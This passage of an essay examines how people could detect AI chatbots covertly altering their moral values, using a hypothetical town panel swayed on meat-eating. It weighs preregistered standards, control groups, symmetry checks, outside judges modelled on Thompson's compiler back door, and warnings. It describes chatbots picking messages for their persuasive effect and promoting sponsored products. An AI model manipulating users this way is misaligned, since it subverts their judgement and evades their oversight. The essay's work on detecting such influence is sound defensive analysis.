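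The more serious limitation for a process test is that Srinivasan tells us from the start who is right. To show that her argument doesn't depend on left-wing sympathies, she adds Thomas, who grows up surrounded by people who favour abortion rights and can't stop feeling that abortion is wrong. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible, but she says that if it is wrong and Thomas senses this, he is justified. This is even-handed, but it means that nobody can tell whether Thomas resembles Nour or Radha without first settling the ethics of abortion. The same problem arises for the panel and meat. An externalist process test can describe what has gone wrong in a compromised town, but to apply it someone must already know much of the answer that a content test would require.

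### Telling drift from progress

Wei Dai fears that whole societies could end up like the panel. He suggests that human values, like machine-learning image classifiers, may work well only in conditions similar to those they developed in. AI could take people far outside those conditions, even when it is trying to help, by exposing them to new powers, new addictions, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

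People who saw the danger might ask their AI systems to protect them from *value drift*, an unintended move away from the values they ought to keep. That requires distinguishing drift from philosophical progress, which Dai doubts anyone can do. If people block too few changes, they may be persuaded into worse values, but if they block too many, they may lock in their current mistakes. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because persuasion is easier to measure than good reasoning.

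Dai illustrates the problem with an AI filter that screens your messages by comparing what your friends write with what they would write if nobody had tampered with them. If one of them changes her mind unexpectedly, even after careful thought, she will look compromised. Her own AI might warn her that mentioning the change could get her blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters expected people to think, and anyone who tried to correct the filters would look like another attacker. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a proper defence may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and which kinds lead to the truth. He thinks this could take decades.

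Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is less pessimistic about defence. An attacker who picks a message because it will push you towards some conclusion must be able to predict that effect. Your own AI, if equally capable, can predict it too, and can then warn you or treat your new opinion as weaker evidence of what you would think after proper reflection. After a few such messages, it would also notice that they all pushed the same way. Christiano adds that senders could be made to pay for the harm they caused, and that people might put off their hardest moral questions until the most dangerous period was over, though he worries that many would keep arguing online in the meantime.

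Christiano's argument seems strong where manipulation leads people into errors that a capable assistant can recognise, such as false factual beliefs. But Dai has in mind an ordinary-looking conversation about ethics in which neither you nor your AI can find the mistake. Christiano partly concedes the point. A defender might see that a message favours a conclusion but be unable to tell whether someone picked it for that reason or whether honest discussion leads there too. This is because the defender sees only the message that arrived, not the others the attacker could have sent. In the coin example, the defender sees the ten heads but not the other 990 tosses. Christiano expects this only where the right answer depends on things that other people know but you and your AI don't. He also thinks civilisation may fail to cope with the problem as a whole, though he doesn't consider it especially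 hard in principle.

Others have proposed asking a cautious AI system to help work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and holding back risky questions until the theory is ready. Dai answers that working out such a theory is a philosophical problem. If AI systems are worse at philosophy than at science, they may be little help with it, and people might be unable to tell whether the systems were helping or doing harm. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse similarly doubted that having AI systems evaluate their own evaluations would work well enough. One critic objects that Dai has defined the problem so broadly that nothing could count as solving it, and fears that people will use it to justify policies with very large downsides, such as pausing AI. The objection is fair when applied to the demand for a complete theory of good reasoning, because a town council could reject a particular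 chatbot without one, as long as somebody's standards were still sound enough to recognise what was wrong with it.

Another AI safety researcher told Dai he was optimistic because, over the last few centuries, moral and philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology unsettled people's values. But he acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would not see it as corruption.

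## Which checks do not depend on the evaluators' own account?

If corrupted values look fine to the people who hold them, questioning those people more closely won't reveal much. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the chatbot that was changing their moral ratings about as likeable and convincing as the one that avoided morality. The influence showed up only in the comparison with the neutral conversations. All ten members of the panel in Mara's town have used the chatbot for years, so the council needs evidence from a similar comparison.

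### Writing the standard down first

The easiest safeguard is a letter that Mara posts before the influence begins. It should name conditions that a stranger could check, so that nobody whose judgment has been compromised has to decide later which arguments were good. She might write that she will trust a change of mind about meat only if she has read a livestock farmer's best reply and still holds the new view three months after her last conversation with the chatbot.

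Such a letter guards against altered standards, and if it also records her opinions, it helps with biased attribution. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their predictions before collecting data. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, which in some conditions promoted sponsored books. They preregistered the predictions that open warnings and labels would make the chatbot less persuasive and that people would stand by their choices after learning about the sponsorship. The results supported neither prediction. Without the record, the researchers could easily have come to believe that they had expected these results.

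Even these conditions can rule out a good change that nobody foresaw, such as one caused by six months with goats. The letter is also little use if Mara wrote it after the chatbot had begun to influence her. And today's Mara may interpret her old words by her new standards and decide that a farmer's blog post she once skimmed was his best reply.

### People who never used it

A group without access to the chatbot shows what would have happened anyway. This group should be chosen at random, as with the sanctuary jobs. It is too late for this in Mara's town, but the council could find a town where the chatbot hasn't launched and ask the company to give a random half of the households access a year before the rest. Nobody would have to remember or explain anything, so the method would work even with missing records and biased attribution.

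The groups must be large enough for a real difference to stand out from chance. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where *d* is the shift in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. In Kalla's field experiment, a single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, and detecting that takes about 120 people per group. His secret chatbot moved them by 0.034 in eight weeks, which would take about 13,600.

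Asking everyone's opinion beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, about 4,900 per group would be enough to detect the smaller shift. A longer trial might also help. If the shift grew by 0.034 every eight weeks, it would reach about 0.22 after a year, and the council would need about 320 people per group even without the earlier answers. But Kalla's experiment can't show whether small shifts accumulate.

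Unexposed people also talk to their neighbours. If they pick up half of the new view second-hand, the difference between the groups halves and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. An influence can also change many people's views without moving the average. Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards severity, so it could have had this effect in an evenly divided town.

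### Could it have gone the other way?

A trial might show that the chatbot changed people's values but not whether it gave them good reasons. A symmetry check tests whether the same process could have produced the opposite value equally well. The council would have the company reverse the chatbot's goal, so that it kept whatever messages made people comfortable with eating meat. If the reversed version worked just as well, the chatbot's success would depend little on which view is right, and being persuaded by it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The panel wouldn't have to judge any arguments, so the check works even if the chatbot has altered the panel's standards.

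The e-book experiment included a symmetry check. The sponsored books, a fifth of the catalogue, were chosen at random, so they were no better on average than the others. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used a search engine that listed them near the top. The chatbot could presumably have sold people a different fifth just as well, so people could learn almost nothing about a book from its enthusiasm.

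The answer can depend on what the researchers measure. Costello and colleagues found that most AI models could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they could lower it. Their fourth experiment also asked people to draft a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for one, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points. So debunking a theory had more effect than promoting it on what people would say publicly, though not on what they believed. Mara's chatbot might likewise shift people's opinions about meat equally well in both directions but shift their orders more easily in one.

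An uneven result is harder to interpret. If the chatbot does better when it argues against meat, the case against meat may be stronger, or the audience may already have sympathised with animals. An even result could also mislead if the audience's prejudice cancelled the advantage of the better case. The people in both halves of the test should also start from similar views. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways.

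### Judges with a different history

Computer security has a close parallel to the compromised panel. A compiler is a program that translates source code into code a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so the old version has to translate the new one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how to use this to hide a back door. He altered a compiler in two ways. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a password he knew. When it translated a clean copy of the compiler, it put both alterations back. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still contain them.

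Reading the source code would therefore reveal nothing. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson's victims didn't notice even when they examined the machine code, because the compiler had rigged the tool they used to examine it. A panel with altered standards has the same problem. Its written principles may be sound, but its members check their thinking with the minds the chatbot changed.

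*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to check a suspect compiler using an unrelated one. In the simplest case, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result will match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler can be slow or even malicious, provided that its faults don't affect this particular test. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the unrelated one after the attack.

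The council could similarly give Mara's letter and the transcripts to people who have never used the chatbot, ask them to apply her old standards, and compare their verdict with hers. These people needn't be wise or share her views about animals. Even the butcher could take part, if he were willing to apply her old standards rather than his own. If the outsiders agree with one another and disagree with Mara, her standards have probably shifted without her noticing.

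People can't produce a bit-for-bit match, though. Honest readers of the same letter will differ somewhat, so the council would need several to see how much disagreement is normal. The readers must also not share the panel's faults, which is hard to ensure because a neighbouring town may use the same model under another brand name.

Even a perfect match would not show that Mara's old standards were good. If they were poor, outsiders who applied them faithfully would reproduce her mistakes. Wheeler's test has a similar limit, since it establishes that a compiler does what its source code specifies, but not that the source code is good.

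### Warnings and training

Forewarning is meant to protect people while the influence is happening. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%. In the pooled results, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the AI would take to the general notice had no detectable additional effect.

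Some of the change was probably the same drift towards the middle that complicates Teng and colleagues' results. This drift would have affected warned and unwarned people alike, so Orchinik and Rand rely on the comparison between the two groups.

Other warnings have worked less well. In the e-book experiment, an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book only from 61% to 56%, a difference that could easily have been chance. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the influence. Perhaps a warning works better against an opponent in an argument than against words people have put into their own essays, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

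Even a warning that works may not improve anyone's judgement. Take the invented optimizer that persuaded 75% of people when its claim was true and 70% when it was false. If a warning halves both figures, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded stays the same:

$$\frac{75}{70} = \frac{37.5}{35} \approx 1.07.$$

Fewer people would end up with false beliefs, but fewer would also end up with true ones, and anyone still persuaded would have no better evidence than before. The warning raises the ratio only if it blocks false claims more often than true ones.

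Some interventions seem to fail to do this. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a tutorial of about fifteen minutes in which they played a language model in training. It lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but the persuasion rate fell for a children's charity and a hotel recommendation as well as for a scam. The payments were imaginary, so people may have been less careful than usual. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were told that ChatGPT was biased against their party found it less persuasive, although its messages were meant to correct their misconceptions.

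Training can sometimes improve judgement, however. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes a game that teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques. In trials with 2,326 participants, players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. The butcher and the vegan might agree on a list of such techniques even though they disagree about meat. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they knew which messages were misinformation, and there is no agreed list of misleading moral arguments.

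### Keeping deliberation away from competition

Paul Christiano has proposed separating *deliberation*, in which people work out what to value by learning, reflecting and settling disagreements, from the *competition* that distorts it. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it favours whichever ideas spread best. Pausing it would need everyone's agreement, so Christiano suggests that people could instead delegate it to AI systems that earn money for them and keep them safe. People could then take their time over moral questions without falling behind rivals who thought less.

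If this worked, it would prevent altered standards instead of detecting them. It depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend, and it wouldn't repair damage already done. Christiano also concedes that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side, because people have to talk to one another to deliberate well, and every conversation is a chance to manipulate somebody. He suggests that groups could agree on rules against manipulation, or deliberate separately for a long time before comparing their conclusions. Separation would also produce judges who have different histories.

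Wei Dai doubts that people would deliberate well without competition. Good habits of thought may have spread because societies that had them conquered or outperformed the others, and without that pressure they might drift the way fashions do. He adds that much thinking and talking is an attempt to gain status, so how people would reason if they no longer needed status is hard to predict. Christiano accepts that competition keeps some communities from going badly wrong, but sees little evidence that permanent decline would be common.

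Dai and Christiano disagree about how much is at stake. Dai thinks failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy about 10% of it, and harder ones another 10%. Both figures are rough personal estimates.

### An AI that corrects people's reasoning

Dai has suggested that AI systems could support people's philosophical reasoning and correct its errors, using a true theory of what makes such reasoning good. He calls this *metaphilosophical paternalism*. Such an assistant might point out that the panel was treating compassion as evidence and had never asked for the other side's case. This is the only check here that tries to repair standards after something has altered them. But nobody has the theory yet, and Dai wants AI development paused while people look for it.

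One critic objects that many people will judge any such theory by whether it contradicts beliefs they already hold. The only way to talk them out of this might be persuasion that would work equally well for any conclusion. Dai hopes that a good theory might attract people anyway, or that they might accept it before anyone has worked out which of their beliefs it overturns. In her letter, Mara similarly commits to a standard before she knows where it leads.

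Somebody would still have to check the assistant. If the panel accepts a correction because it sounds convincing, the assistant has the same power over them as the chatbot had. The panel might also keep making the assistant's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had followed a biased system in a mock medical task went on making its errors without it.

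The council could run a symmetry check to see whether the assistant finds fault with arguments for meat as readily as with arguments against it. The council could also give the assistant only tasks whose results people can verify. For example, it is fairly safe to have the assistant find farmers' replies that the chatbot never mentioned, because anyone can read them, but the council would need to trust the assistant much more to ask it whether those replies succeed.

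### Going slowly

The council could also wait until the new view has lasted some years before rewriting the school syllabus. A change that fades on its own needs no further investigation. Many persuasive effects do fade, though the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations had not disappeared after a month. Teng and colleagues note that people who change their opinions to match other people's usually change back within about three days, so their chatbot's effect lasted longer than ordinary conformity.

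Waiting gives the other checks time to work, but it doesn't reveal what caused a change. Teng and colleagues' participants kept their new ratings for two weeks whether the chatbot had made them stricter or more lenient, so the fact that a change lasted didn't show that it was for the better. Waiting also achieves little if the chatbot keeps talking to everyone in the meantime.

Keeping a change reversible has a similar limit, because people may not want to reverse it. Participants in the e-book experiment could swap their book for a dollar, and they were offered the swap again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. The share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Perhaps most of them really liked what they had chosen, but Mara's contentment with a drug would look the same. Reversibility protects those who later change their minds, and Christiano would restrict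 some binding commitments for that reason. He worries more about people locking in a poor view than about their holding it for a while.

### Behind, or uncorrupted?

Comparison with an unexposed group, however large, can show that exposure changed people's values, but not that it corrupted them. Suppose that in the 1780s somebody had kept a random group of British people from reading about the slave ships. That group would probably have remained more tolerant of slavery than everyone else. The difference would have shown that the reading influenced people, but it would have been absurd to treat the unexposed group as the healthy one. People who have never used Mara's chatbot may likewise have missed moral progress rather than avoided corruption. Outside judges may also reject a change only because they haven't yet heard the reasons for it.

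Once the comparison is over, the council can test this by giving the unexposed group the chatbot's factual claims in plain text, alongside replies chosen by people who defend eating meat. If the group's views then change about as much as the chatbot users' views did, the reasons were probably enough to produce the change. If the group's views hardly change, the users were probably responding to something else, such as the selection of facts or the chatbot's company in the evenings.

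This check works less well for a change like the one the animals produced, because plain text can't convey the experience of spending six months with goats. The unexposed group would have to work with the animals, and would then no longer be unexposed.

### Putting the chatbot to the test

Mara thinks that the books changed her mind, though she also talked to the chatbot most evenings. Suppose the council runs its trial in the other town, with meat-eaters who start out with views like hers. After a year, 10% of those without the chatbot have come to think that eating animals is wrong, compared with 40% of those who have it. At least

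$$\frac{40-10}{40} = 75\%$$

of the converts among its users would not have changed their minds that year without it. If Mara is a typical convert, there is at least a 75% chance that the chatbot made the difference, whatever she remembers about the books. These are averages, though, so an old email showing that she had given up lamb before she first used the chatbot would count for more than the whole trial.

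The council then runs the symmetry check on undecided people. The original chatbot persuades 35% of them that eating animals is wrong, and the reversed one persuades 33% that it is fine. With rates this close, the fact that Mara was persuaded would be almost no evidence that eating animals is wrong. If the reversed chatbot had persuaded only 5%, her conviction might be some evidence, but the council would first have to ask whether these people were already fond of animals.

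The company could make checking easier by releasing the messages that the chatbot considered and rejected, along with their predicted effects. Mara never saw these messages. If they include strong replies from farmers that scored badly because they made people hesitate, she will know what her evening conversations with the chatbot left out. She could then give those replies and her old letter to the butcher and the vegan, and ask them both whether she has met her own conditions.
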